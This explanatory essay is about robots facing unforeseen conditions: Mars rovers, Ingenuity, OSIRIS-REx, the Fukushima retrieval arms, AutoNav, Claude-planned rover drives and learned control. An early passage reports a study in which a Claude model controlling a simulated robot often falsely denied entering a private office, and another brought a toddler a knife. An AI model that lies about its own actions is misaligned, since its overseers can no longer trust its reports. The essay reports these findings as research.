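Learning by trial and error can cause damage. If each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking a glass, a robot has less than a 2% chance of completing 400 attempts without breaking one. Xu and colleagues reduce the risk by keeping the robot close to the large model's proposals and by letting a person take over. Mistakes in their tasks are also easy to recover from, because a robot that misses a socket with a plug can usually try again. A humanoid that practises walking can damage itself each time it falls. *Robot Trains Robot* describes a system in which a robot arm holds and protects a learning humanoid, detects its failures and puts it back in position. This works in a laboratory, but few homes have a second robot.

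The robot also has to know whether it succeeded. In both *π\*0.6* and *RL Token*, people judged each attempt, and people also reset the scene for the next one. An automatic judge could replace some of this work, but its mistakes matter most when the robot is still bad at the task. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures. If the robot succeeds 65% of the time, about 94% of the attempts that the judge approves are real successes. If the robot succeeds only 5% of the time, the share is

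$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 32\%.$$

Two thirds of the supposed successes that the robot learns from would then be failures. Practice can make this worse, because the robot may learn movements that the judge wrongly labels as successes.

Language models that control a robot could report on their own success, but these reports are not yet reliable. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed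 the situations to provoke failures, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use. But a robot that keeps notes on its own work could store a false report and rely on it in every later attempt.

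## What unforeseen conditions have done to robots in hazardous places

When a robot practises in a laboratory, people reset the scene and replace what breaks. Nobody can do either on Mars, so one bad landing can end a mission. Engineers have documented several cases of robots meeting conditions their designers had not expected.

These robots ran mostly on hand-written software, so they had no training distribution. They relied on their designers' assumptions about soil, visible texture or radiation, which can also be wrong. Replacing a learned policy with hand-written rules therefore doesn't remove the risk of failure in unforeseen conditions.

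| Robot | What the designers assumed | What it met | First sign of trouble | Who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSight's burrowing probe | Loose sand that grips the hull | A thick, firm crust | The probe stopped sinking | A team on Earth, over almost two years | Never reached its depth |
| Spirit rover | Ground firm enough to drive on | Soft sand under a crust | The wheels slipped | A team on Earth, over more than seven months | Never got free |
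| Ingenuity helicopter | Flat, pebbly ground | Steep, almost featureless sand | The software lost track of the ground | Its own software, within seconds | Crashed |
| OSIRIS-REx spacecraft | A landing area 50 m across | Safe areas at most 16 m across | Images from close up | A team on Earth, over almost two years | Collected its sample |
| Fukushima's telescopic arm | Cameras that survive the radiation | Cameras that failed | The picture was lost | Workers at the plant, over several weeks | Collected under a gram |

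### Ground that looked safe

NASA's InSight lander carried a probe to measure the heat flowing out of Mars. The probe, nicknamed the mole, was a 40 cm pile driver meant to pull a tether with temperature sensors at least 3 metres into the ground.

A hammer inside InSight's HP3 mole drives it forward, but only if friction between the soil and the hull holds the mole in place against the recoil from each stroke. Spohn, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *The InSight HP3 mole on Mars*, explain that the designers expected loose soil similar to quartz sand, which falls back against the hull and grips it. The mole instead landed on a firm crust, in which a hole keeps its shape. According to Spohn (2021), the mole rocked about a point midway along its hull and carved a pit 7 cm deep and 5 to 6 cm wide, removing some of the soil it needed to grip. It first stopped at a depth of 31 cm.

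The team tried to compensate for the missing friction by pressing with the lander's robotic arm, and used a spare arm on Earth to prepare. They needed almost two years to find the root cause. They stopped hammering in January 2021, with the mole just over 40 cm deep. DLR's *InSight mission* (2024), from the German space agency that supplied the probe, reports that the crust's depth was 20 cm and that data from orbit had shown no sign of it. After the hammering stopped, the researchers used the mole to measure temperatures near the surface, so the experiment was a partial success.

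In April 2009, more than five years into a mission planned for three months, the Spirit rover also met a crust, and its wheels broke through and sank into the soft sand underneath. *Mars Rover Yielding New Clues While Lodged in Martian Soil* (2009) describes three or more layers of soil under a blanket of darker sand. Little of this hazard was visible to a camera. Astronomy's *Rover Spirit embedded in martian soil* (2009) reports that wheel slip during the first two weeks of attempts to drive out had partly buried the wheels by early May.

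The team then moved the experiments to Earth, where they built a sandbox with simulated Martian soil and drove a test rover into it backwards, as Spirit had gone in. They tried driving straight ahead, turning on the spot and moving sideways like a crab. Between rounds they could free the test rover with plywood ramps, which JPL notes were not available to Spirit. In August they added a lighter test rover (JPL, *Second Test Rover Added for 'Free Spirit' Tests*, 2009). A full copy of Spirit presses much harder on the soil in these tests than Spirit did on Mars, because everything weighs about 2.6 times as much on Earth.

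In October the team rehearsed for five days, judging each move only from the data that the test rover sent back, as they would have to with Spirit. The real escape drives began in November, seven months after Spirit got stuck, and JPL expected slow progress "if any". According to *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026), NASA eventually gave up, and the incident is one reason rover teams plan routes so cautiously.

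A sandbox can reproduce only the soil properties that the team knows. *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) explains that a rover cannot measure the exact properties of a sand ripple, and that planners on Earth find them very hard to infer. Its example is Curiosity, a later rover that crossed some large ripples but failed at others. Curiosity was driving through sand partly because sharp embedded rocks had unexpectedly punctured its wheels, which were not designed for them, and its drivers had begun to favour softer ground. This protected the wheels but shortened the daily drives and exposed the rover more often to the kind of terrain that had trapped Spirit.

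### A fallback that needed the failing sensor

Spirit's team could take months to respond because a stuck rover stays where it is. The Ingenuity helicopter's software had to handle any problem in flight within seconds and without help from Earth. Ingenuity's last flight lasted 32 seconds, and a radio signal takes at least four minutes to travel between Earth and Mars.

Ingenuity's software estimated the helicopter's motion by adding up readings from motion sensors, a method called dead reckoning. Small errors build up, so a camera also tracked features on the ground, and the software used their shift between images to correct the estimate. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs measurements by their uncertainty, combined these sources with altimeter readings.

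If the ground has no features to track, the corrections stop. Suppose the software's idea of which way is down is wrong by a small angle $\theta$, in radians. When the software believes the helicopter is hovering level, it is really tilted, and it accelerates sideways without the software registering it. With $g$ for gravity, its unregistered speed after $t$ seconds is

$$v = g\,\theta\,t.$$

On the last flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, about 12 seconds passed between the loss of tracking and the landing. In Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s², a tilt error of about 0.65° over that time is enough to produce a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, the most the landing gear was designed for.

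The trouble built up over three flights. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) reports that Flight 70, on 22 December 2023, crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand the helicopter had flown over. According to SpaceNews, the navigation system was starting to have difficulty, but its performance was still within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71, the software detected the problem and triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit, apparently without damage.

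The software had therefore raised an alarm and switched to a fallback, as a runtime monitor should. But a gentle landing requires a good estimate of sideways speed, which the helicopter had lost. The fallback controller of Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone avoids this problem by requiring a backup plan that uses only trusted sensors. Ingenuity had no other way to measure its sideways speed over bare sand.

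Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the team determine the helicopter's location. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, began to descend after 19 seconds and ran out of features to track about a second later. It hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, told CBS News that this was probably the steepest slope it had ever landed on. The impact suddenly rotated the helicopter to match the slope, which snapped all four blades.

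This is the most likely explanation, but it has not been confirmed. The team first thought the blades had struck the ground, but dropped the idea because all four had broken at a similar point. Fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 may also have weakened the blades.

Featureless ground was a known hazard before Ingenuity left Earth. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) cites an earlier rover mission on which visual tracking failed because of it. JPL explains that Ingenuity's designers had planned for pebbly, flat ground, which was reasonable for a test of up to five flights. The assumption failed because Ingenuity made 67 more flights, into areas that nobody had chosen for their texture.

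The team also took this risk knowingly. In The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity*, the leader of the team at AeroVironment, which helped build the helicopter, recalls asking colleagues whether it should retire somewhere picturesque or keep going until it failed. The overwhelming majority wanted to keep going, because the mission was a technology test whose purpose was to learn about flight on Mars.

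### Enough time to change the plan

The OSIRIS-REx spacecraft had to briefly touch the asteroid Bennu, collect loose material and leave. Measurements of Bennu's heat and radar echoes from Earth had suggested a fairly smooth surface. After arriving in December 2018, the spacecraft found boulders almost everywhere. Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues, in *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, describe how the team adapted.

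The mission's designers had promised to deliver the spacecraft to within 25 metres of a chosen point. The largest areas without hazards had a radius of at most 8 metres, about a tenth of the planned area. To see how much this matters, suppose the landing error is equally large in every direction and follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along each axis. The chance of landing within a circle of radius $R$ is then

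$$P = 1 - e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Before launch, engineers expected the error to nearly always stay below 17 to 20 metres (three standard deviations). If the limit is 20 metres, $\sigma$ is 6.7 metres, and the spacecraft would land inside a 25-metre circle 99.9% of the time but inside an 8-metre circle about half the time.

The team reduced the error in two ways. They replaced cautious assumptions about the engines and the spacecraft's path with measurements from the flight so far. They also changed the descent navigation from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and so gives height well but not sideways position, to Natural Feature Tracking. This method, already developed as a backup, compared camera images with known surface features. Together, the changes cut the expected error to between 5.7 and 8.1 metres at the four best sites. Even at 8.1 metres, the formula gives a 99%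 chance of landing inside the 8-metre circle.

Real sites were not neat circles, so the team also sent up new software that could call off the landing. It predicted where the spacecraft would touch down and compared the prediction, including its uncertainty, with a map of hazards that people had prepared on Earth. If contact looked too risky at a height of 5 metres, the spacecraft would fire its engines and leave. Berry and colleagues could then rank sites by

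$$P_{\text{success}} = 1 - P_{\text{called off}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

The new software mainly turned unsafe contacts into cancelled attempts. For example, if a site had a 15% chance of a bad landing, the software might reduce that to 0.5% by cancelling 20% of attempts. Success would fall from 85% to 79.5%, but the spacecraft would almost certainly survive to try again. Unlike Ingenuity's emergency landing, cancelling an attempt took the spacecraft away from the danger.

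The team chose a site a year after arrival, and the spacecraft collected its sample there in October 2020. Draper's *OSIRIS-REx Collects a Sample from Asteroid Bennu* attributes the success to the switch to feature tracking, which the company had worked on. The switch was possible because the spacecraft could wait in orbit while the team studied the surface, its software could be changed from Earth, and it already carried the cameras the new method needed.

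### Robots that workers can still repair

Going inside a damaged reactor is almost as hard as going to another planet, but people can work just outside it. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima left about 880 tons of melted fuel and other debris in three reactors, according to ANS's *TEPCO to begin second trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris*. TEPCO, which owns the plant, needs samples to plan how to remove the rest.

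The Star's *A robot will soon try to remove melted nuclear fuel* (2024) reports that the first retrieval was due in late 2021. It also describes a May 2024 demonstration in which a telescopic device lowered tongs onto a heap of gravel and picked up a piece. Gravel resembles only some of the debris. *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris* (Marcus, 2026) recounts that a 2019 investigation found some deposits that a robot could grip and move, and others that looked much harder to deal with.

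Equipment problems, rather than difficulty grasping the debris, stopped the first attempt to retrieve fuel debris at Fukushima. ANS's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024) describes a problem with the arm in August and failed cameras in September. Workers finished replacing a camera on 24 October, and the device reached the debris six days later, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association. The same camera failure might have been permanent on Mars, where no one could have replaced the camera.

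The failure also changed the plans for a larger robotic arm, which the Japanese decommissioning research institute IRID had been developing since 2017 (IRID, 2026). The arm has 18 axes, is 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tons. When engineers exposed its cameras to radiation, they could not confirm the radiation resistance specified by the manufacturer. They switched to other cameras, which met their specification but would still not last for the whole job. TEPCO moved the start of the work to the 2026 financial year to allow more tests (TEPCO, 2025).

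TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) shows how engineers now plan for failure. A second, two-armed robot sits in a sealed box outside the reactor and can replace worn-out cameras. If every camera fails at once, operators can still withdraw the arm with a stored program and a virtual model of its surroundings. They monitor the motor current so they can pull the arm back before a joint fails. If the tip jams anyway, they can cut it off and recover the rest.

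Operators also practised the arm's movements on full-size copies of the entrance, where the arm has only 1 to 2 cm of clearance. Tests before entry caught several faults, including a communications error that TEPCO (2026) traced to water in a connector. In July 2026, while the valve to the reactor was still closed, a brake in one joint would not release, and the engineers concluded that the motor needed replacing.

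The arm finally entered the reactor on 2 October 2026, as Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports. It will first cut away obstacles and build a 3D model of the interior, and TEPCO expects to collect debris in 2027. The two earlier retrievals brought out about 0.9 grams, a billionth of the total debris. This caution keeps surprises small and repairable, but it makes the work too slow for most other uses of robots.

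### Why some teams recovered and others did not

In most of these cases, the robot provided the evidence and people worked out what to do. Ingenuity is the exception, because no one could intervene during a flight. OSIRIS-REx made its final decisions alone, but it used software and a hazard map that the team had prepared after seeing the surface.

Time and a good replica on Earth did not guarantee a fix. Spirit's team had months and two test rovers, and the mole's team had two years and a spare arm, yet both failed. Spirit's wheels lacked grip, and the mole's hull lacked friction. OSIRIS-REx lacked accuracy, which better software could get from the cameras and engines already on board. But software can't add a stronger hammer or a wider wheel, and a learned policy would have the same limit however quickly it adapted. Faster adaptation might have helped most on Ingenuity, but even a perfect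 policy would have needed another source of information about the helicopter's speed.

Five cases can suggest this pattern but not establish it, and they are not a random sample. People investigate crashes at length but may give a harmless surprise only one paragraph. On its sixth flight, in May 2021, Ingenuity lost one navigation image, which gave all later images the wrong timestamps. Fierce Sensors' *Ingenuity Mars copter survives 6th flight glitch, lands safely* reports that the helicopter swung by up to 20 degrees and still landed safely. If it had crashed, the incident would probably be as well known as Flight 72.

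An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose robots meet 100 surprises, 10 of which cause serious damage, and engineers publish detailed accounts of 80% of the damaging ones and 5% of the others. Readers would find 8 accounts of surprises that caused serious damage and 4 or 5 of surprises that did not. Nearly two thirds of the published cases would involve serious damage, although only 10% of all the surprises did.

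The record can also understate the harm, because the surprises that destroy a robot most completely are the hardest to learn from. Engineers were able to revise their first explanation of Ingenuity's crash because the helicopter kept transmitting afterward and the Perseverance rover could photograph its broken blades. A robot that falls silent far from any camera may leave nothing to investigate.

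## Learned autonomy in space and other hazardous places

Learning could in principle prepare a robot for more kinds of ground than its designers can write rules for. But before a first visit to a planet or moon, there is almost no data from the destination. Engineers can record many kitchens before they sell a kitchen robot, but for another planet they have only images from orbit, perhaps recordings from an earlier mission, and simulations that rest on guesses about the soil. The designers of InSight's mole did not expect the crust that stopped it, and a policy trained only in simulated loose sand would have been no better prepared.

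### Slow computers and slow signals

Radiation in space flips bits in computer memory, so missions use hardened processors that are decades behind ordinary ones. The Perseverance rover, on Mars since 2021, carries both kinds, and *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The main computer runs at 133 MHz and has 128 MiB of memory. An old phone chip, which the rover used for radio contact with the Ingenuity helicopter, has four cores at 2.36 GHz. In a simulation of harsh radiation, about 4,300 bits a day flipped in the phone chip, with nothing to correct them. About 13 a day flipped in the main computer, and its hardware corrected them.

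Large pretrained models don't fit in the memory of the main computer or the phone chip. At one byte per parameter, the 5 billion parameters of $\pi_{0.7}$ would need 37 times the memory of the main computer and three times that of the phone chip.

Running the model on Earth instead brings in delay. Mars is on average 225 million km away, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). With $d$ for the distance and $c$ for the speed of light, a radio signal takes

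$$t = \frac{d}{c} \approx \frac{225{,}000{,}000 \text{ km}}{300{,}000 \text{ km/s}} = 750 \text{ s} = 12.5 \text{ minutes}$$

each way. The real delay is usually much longer, because people have to study the data and write new commands, and the rover hears from them about once a day.

### Stopping to wait for Earth

Spacecraft have a general fallback called safe mode. When the onboard software detects a serious fault, it stops the current activity, switches off nonessential equipment, keeps the power and temperature steady, and waits for instructions. Safe mode doesn't depend on diagnosing the fault, so it also works for many faults that nobody foresaw, but it requires a state in which the spacecraft can survive for days.

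A landing has no such state. The descent through the Martian atmosphere takes about seven minutes. At Mars's average distance from Earth, a rover has landed or crashed more than five minutes before the first signal from its descent reaches Earth. Perseverance used software that compared camera images with a map made from orbit and steered towards safer ground. People had marked the hazards on the map beforehand, as they had for OSIRIS-REx at Bennu.

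On the surface of Mars, Perseverance can nearly always stop, and for years it often stopped because its position was uncertain. It tracks its position by following features from one image to the next, and small errors add up to as much as 35 metres on a long drive. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the rover could then stop early in case it was too close to a hazard. Specialists on Earth would match its pictures to orbital images and send back its location, which could take a day or more.

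Since February 2026, the rover has been able to do the matching itself on the phone chip. Nash and colleagues tested this on 264 earlier stops and found an accuracy of 0.36 metres, with no large outliers. By the 3/n rule, the rate of serious errors is probably below about 1.1%.

The engineers first ran the system on Mars in "shadow mode", calculating positions that the rover did not use. The chip does each calculation at least twice and the rover compares the answers. In one early test, faulty memory made the two answers differ by 1 mm. The rover rejected both because its rule required an exact match. The team then wrote software to avoid the faulty memory cells and relaxed the rule to allow differences of about 10 cm.

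### How Perseverance checks the ground

Perseverance can use a system called AutoNav to find its own way between points that people choose. The part that decides whether a path is safe uses geometry rather than learning. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes it and the reasoning behind it. The rover takes a detour if the software wrongly rejects a safe path, but wrongly accepting an unsafe one may end the mission, because nobody can go to Mars to fix the rover.

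Too much caution can also leave a rover stuck. The software on Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity treated the rover as a point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius, so the rover never drove over rocks that would have fitted under its belly. The software often found no path where rocks covered 10% of the ground, and in Jezero Crater, where Perseverance landed, they cover up to 15 to 20%.

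The new method, ACE, considers each wheel separately. For every position along a possible path, it draws a box around the area that a wheel might touch and finds the lowest and highest ground inside. It then calculates the worst tilt, belly clearance and suspension angles that these heights allow. For a simplified vehicle with a front and a rear wheel a distance $l$ apart, at heights $z_f$ and $z_r$, the tilt $\theta$ satisfies

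$$\frac{z_f^{\min} - z_r^{\max}}{l} \;\le\; \sin\theta \;\le\; \frac{z_f^{\max} - z_r^{\min}}{l}.$$

Suppose the wheels are 1 metre apart, and the ground is between 0 and 10 cm high under the front wheel and between 0 and 5 cm high under the rear wheel. The tilt then lies between −2.9° and 5.7°. With a limit of 5°, the software would reject the position, even if the rover's actual tilt would be only 3°. The calculation needs no trial and error, so it is fast enough for the old processor.

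A learned model can speed up the search for a safe path without weakening the safety check. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes a research version in which a model ranks possible paths and ACE still tests them. If one path in ten is safe and the order is random, the software has to test about ten on average to find a safe one. If the ranking puts enough safe paths near the top that half of those pass, it has to test about two. On unfamiliar terrain the ranking may be useless, which would waste computing time but not endanger the rover.

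### Where the built-in caution failed

ACE bounds the shape of the ground but doesn't measure how firm it is. In autumn 2024, Perseverance began to climb a hill that its planners thought would be easy because it looked like ground rovers had crossed before. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the soil was far looser than expected and that slipping wheels ended many drives early. The planners eventually got the rover up the hill by heading for a side where rocks showed through, and by driving backwards and across the slope.

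The designers' limits can also be too strict for a new place. AutoNav could not drive between 20 March and 24 May 2024, because the terrain was too rocky or steeper than its limit of 16°. Engineers had set that limit from the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand. A team raised the limit after simulations showed that this was acceptable, and also revised the software. The rover switched to the new software in August 2025, but some of the new driving features stayed off until engineers could finish testing them. The tests were delayed because engineers had removed motors from the test rover on Earth for another experiment.

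Perseverance also met the kind of ground that brought down Ingenuity. One 75-metre stretch had so little visible texture that motion tracking failed 34 times, 42% of all such failures in the mission up to December 2025. Two drives stopped. The rover's team had days to respond, whereas Ingenuity's software had only seconds when it lost tracking. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual response to these failures and required tracking to work only once every 20 metres. They knew that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground had proved firm.

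In all three cases the rover stopped safely and people did the adapting, which is easy to miss in the usual summary of its autonomy. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that the rover had covered 45.22 km by 11 October 2026, more than 90% of it with AutoNav. Nash and colleagues give a similar figure, but they count all distance on which the system either drove or only evaluated the terrain. In Maimone and colleagues' breakdown up to December 2025, the rover steered around hazards by itself for 75% of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for 23%.

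The Perseverance rover adjusts its own timetable on Mars. Since October 2023, planning software has scheduled the rover's activities in response to current conditions and how long each activity really takes, instead of keeping to fixed times (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). This raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

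### Two drives planned by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model running on Earth. JPL's engineers gave Claude images from orbit, slope data, and material from years of driving the rover. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and wrote a list of waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions.

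Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised the result and revised it. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic says the engineers made minor changes to the route, although JPL describes it as made without input from human route planners. In one place, the drivers divided the route more finely because ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. Even a small correction there could matter, because loose sand is the hazard that trapped the Spirit rover.

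Claude's waypoints were fixed once they left Earth, and AutoNav dealt with whatever lay between them, so Claude did not adapt to anything on Mars. The drives are therefore evidence that a language model can do a route planner's work on Earth. The engineers estimate that it could halve the time this planning takes.

Two successful drives are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. Even a long run of successes would be hard to interpret, because the simulation, the engineers and AutoNav could each have caught a bad waypoint. The share of waypoints that engineers had to correct would be a better measure of Claude's skill. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported in August that NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes. collectSPACE's account of the distance record in October credits AutoNav and mentions no further drives planned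 by a language model.

### Learned control in the space station

Learned components have controlled the movements of Astrobees, cube-shaped robots about 30 cm wide that fly inside the International Space Station using electric fans. Two teams that published experiments with Astrobees in 2025 gave the learned components very different amounts of control.

Planning methods common on Earth are largely impractical on computers built for space (Stanford University, 2025). A conventional planner starts with a rough guess at a path and improves it in rounds until the path meets every constraint, such as keeping clear of walls. *Flight Validation of Learning-Based Trajectory Optimization for the Astrobee Free-Flyer* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a Stanford system that speeds up planning by using a neural network to make a better first guess. With that guess, the planner needed 60%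 fewer rounds for movements with rotation, and 50% fewer with obstacles like those in the training data.

The planner still enforces the safety constraints, wherever the guess came from. When obstacles are arranged in an unfamiliar way, a bad guess might slow the planner or leave it without a path, but the planner should not accept a path that breaks a constraint. This protection depends on the accuracy of the planner's map and its model of the robot.

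In the US Naval Research Laboratory's APIARY experiment, a learned policy steered the robot. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) trained it by reinforcement learning in simulated weightlessness, varying the target position and, in some experiments, the mass. The policy received the robot's speed, rate of turn, and distance and angle from the target, and output a force and a torque. The standard software still estimated the robot's position and worked out how to drive the fans. The policy did not use camera images, so unfamiliar scenery could affect it only through the position estimate.

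Before the flight, the team tested the policy in two simulators and on a real Astrobee that floated on air over a granite table. On 27 May 2025 the team had about seven minutes on the station, enough for eight manoeuvres. The first attempt to dock failed, possibly because the robot estimated its position incorrectly. When the error passed a set threshold, the software handed control back to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked even though it lost communication with the ground.

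The test shows that a monitor and a fallback can work in orbit, but it doesn't show a benefit from learning. The learned policy stayed within the limits for success but was less accurate than the standard controller in simulation, on the ground and in the station. One failure in eight manoeuvres is compatible with a failure rate of up to 47%. Chapin and colleagues expect learning to help in harder conditions that they haven't tested yet, such as a failed thruster or an unknown object in the robot's grip. They also acknowledge that engineers can't yet analyse a learned controller mathematically as well as they can a conventional one.

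### From synthetic pictures to real light

A spacecraft that repairs or refuels another has to judge the other's position and orientation from camera images. Few real close-up images exist, so engineers train vision networks on computer-generated ones. SPEED+, a public dataset from Stanford for testing such networks, contains about 60,000 synthetic pictures of a satellite called Tango and about 9,500 photographs of a physical model of it. The photographs were taken in a laboratory where lamps imitate direct sunlight and the softer light that Earth reflects. Networks trained only on the synthetic pictures made much larger errors on the photographs because of covariate shift. The satellite was the same, but the images differed, mostly in glare, shadows and camera noise.

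Park and D'Amico, who worked on the dataset, recovered part of the loss in two ways. They varied the synthetic pictures heavily during training, much as in domain randomisation, and they let the network adjust itself to the new images without any labels. The adjustment uses the network's own estimate $p$ that a given pixel belongs to the satellite. It makes small changes that reduce the average uncertainty

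$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0.47 bits at $p = 0.9$. Only the settings that rescale the network's internal signals change, so the method needs little computing power. But it rewards confidence, and a network can also become more confident of a wrong answer. If glare makes a solar panel look like empty space, lowering $H$ may settle the matter the wrong way. A spacecraft would need an independent check, such as a distance sensor, before it relied on the adjusted network near another satellite.

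### Legged robots underground

Learned control has advanced much further in dangerous but accessible places on Earth. In the final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge in September 2021, teams sent robots to find objects in an underground course with tunnel, urban and cave sections. Radio contact was poor, and one person per team could supervise the robots from outside. The winning team, CERBERUS, used four-legged ANYmal robots and drones.

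A policy trained entirely in simulation controlled the robots' legs. Like RMA, it learned to infer conditions from joint readings, but it also used a height map from the robot's depth sensors. Smoke, dust and water can make these maps inaccurate, so the training included faulty ones, and the policy learned to rely more on the joint readings when the map didn't match the footholds. Its developers, Miki, Lee and colleagues, reported in 2022 that four robots had explored more than 1,700 metres of the competition's courses without falling.

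Zero falls in 1,700 metres was an excellent result for a rescue robot, but it would not be enough for Mars. The true rate could still be as high as about one fall every 570 metres. At that rate, a robot that covered Perseverance's 45 km would fall about 80 times, and any of those falls might break something that nobody could replace.

### Which methods could transfer

The same arithmetic counts against large pretrained models as controllers. Suppose a mission includes 1,000 decisions that could each destroy the robot, and the team wants a 95% chance of getting through them all. The failure rate per decision can then be at most

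$$1 - 0.95^{1/1000} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about 1 in 20,000. It would take roughly 58,000 trials without a failure to show that a policy is this good, and they would have to resemble the destination. The best household robots fail thousands of times more often than that, although many of their failures are harmless.

Faster chips will ease the computing problem before anything eases the problem of a learned policy's mistakes. Perseverance has shown that a mission can use a processor that isn't hardened against radiation if it runs a calculation more than once and compares the results. This catches random memory errors but not a policy's mistakes, because a policy that misjudges soft sand will misjudge it the same way when the calculation is repeated.

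Monitors with fallbacks fit current practice best, since safe mode already works that way. So do learned components that only make suggestions, such as the first guess at an Astrobee's path or the ranking of a rover's routes. Their output goes through a conventional check before it reaches the hardware, so most of their mistakes only waste time. In *AI-based autonomy for aerospace systems*, Pavone defends this division of labour, arguing that learning should augment model-based control rather than replace it. Pavone also sees a place for large pretrained models in helping space robots reason about unstructured environments, which would fit the same arrangement if the models' conclusions were checked first.

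The check is limited by its own assumptions. ACE would accept smooth sand however soft it was, so a learned suggestion that led there would pass. Small movement policies, such as those for walking robots, might help because they respond to slip itself. They need little computing power, and engineers could run one in shadow mode on a rover for months, comparing its choices with what the rover did, before giving it any control.

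### When nobody can help in time

The opposing argument is that this caution suits Mars but not the places scientists hope to explore next. A signal takes more than half an hour to reach Jupiter's moons and over an hour to reach Saturn's. Chapin and colleagues give the example of small submersibles that would explore the ocean under Europa's ice, and Nash and colleagues mention rovers that would drive many kilometres through permanently dark parts of the Moon with little contact. If a probe lasted 20 days and stopped for two days after each of five surprises, it would spend half its time waiting.

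Waiting may also be dangerous in itself. Let $w$ be the chance of losing the robot while it waits for help, and $a$ the chance of losing it if it adapts and carries on alone. If only survival matters, and help from Earth would solve the problem, the robot should act when

$$a < w.$$

The acceptable failure rate for a policy depends on the risk of waiting, $w$. For a rover parked on firm ground, $w$ is close to zero, so even a policy with a 1% risk is worse than waiting. For a submersible that a current is carrying towards a wall of ice, $w$ might be 30%, so a policy that failed 10% of the time would be better than waiting.

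This argument is a sound case for making decisions on board, but those decisions don't have to be learned. Perseverance, for example, landed by itself with conventional software. Learning becomes necessary when the right response depends on something the designers could not have written down. In those cases $a$ is also hardest to estimate, because nobody can test a policy in a place that nobody has seen, such as an unexplored ocean.

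A possible compromise is to let the robot adapt within limits enforced by conventional software, and loosen some of those limits when the evidence supports it. People did this for Perseverance when they raised its tilt limit and let it drive with less frequent tracking. Both decisions relied on knowledge that a robot could carry with it, such as how far it can spin its wheels and still get free. In 2024, the rover went two months without AutoNav, its self-driving system. A probe under the ice might have to make the same kind of change within minutes, and no mission has yet relied on a learned system to do that.
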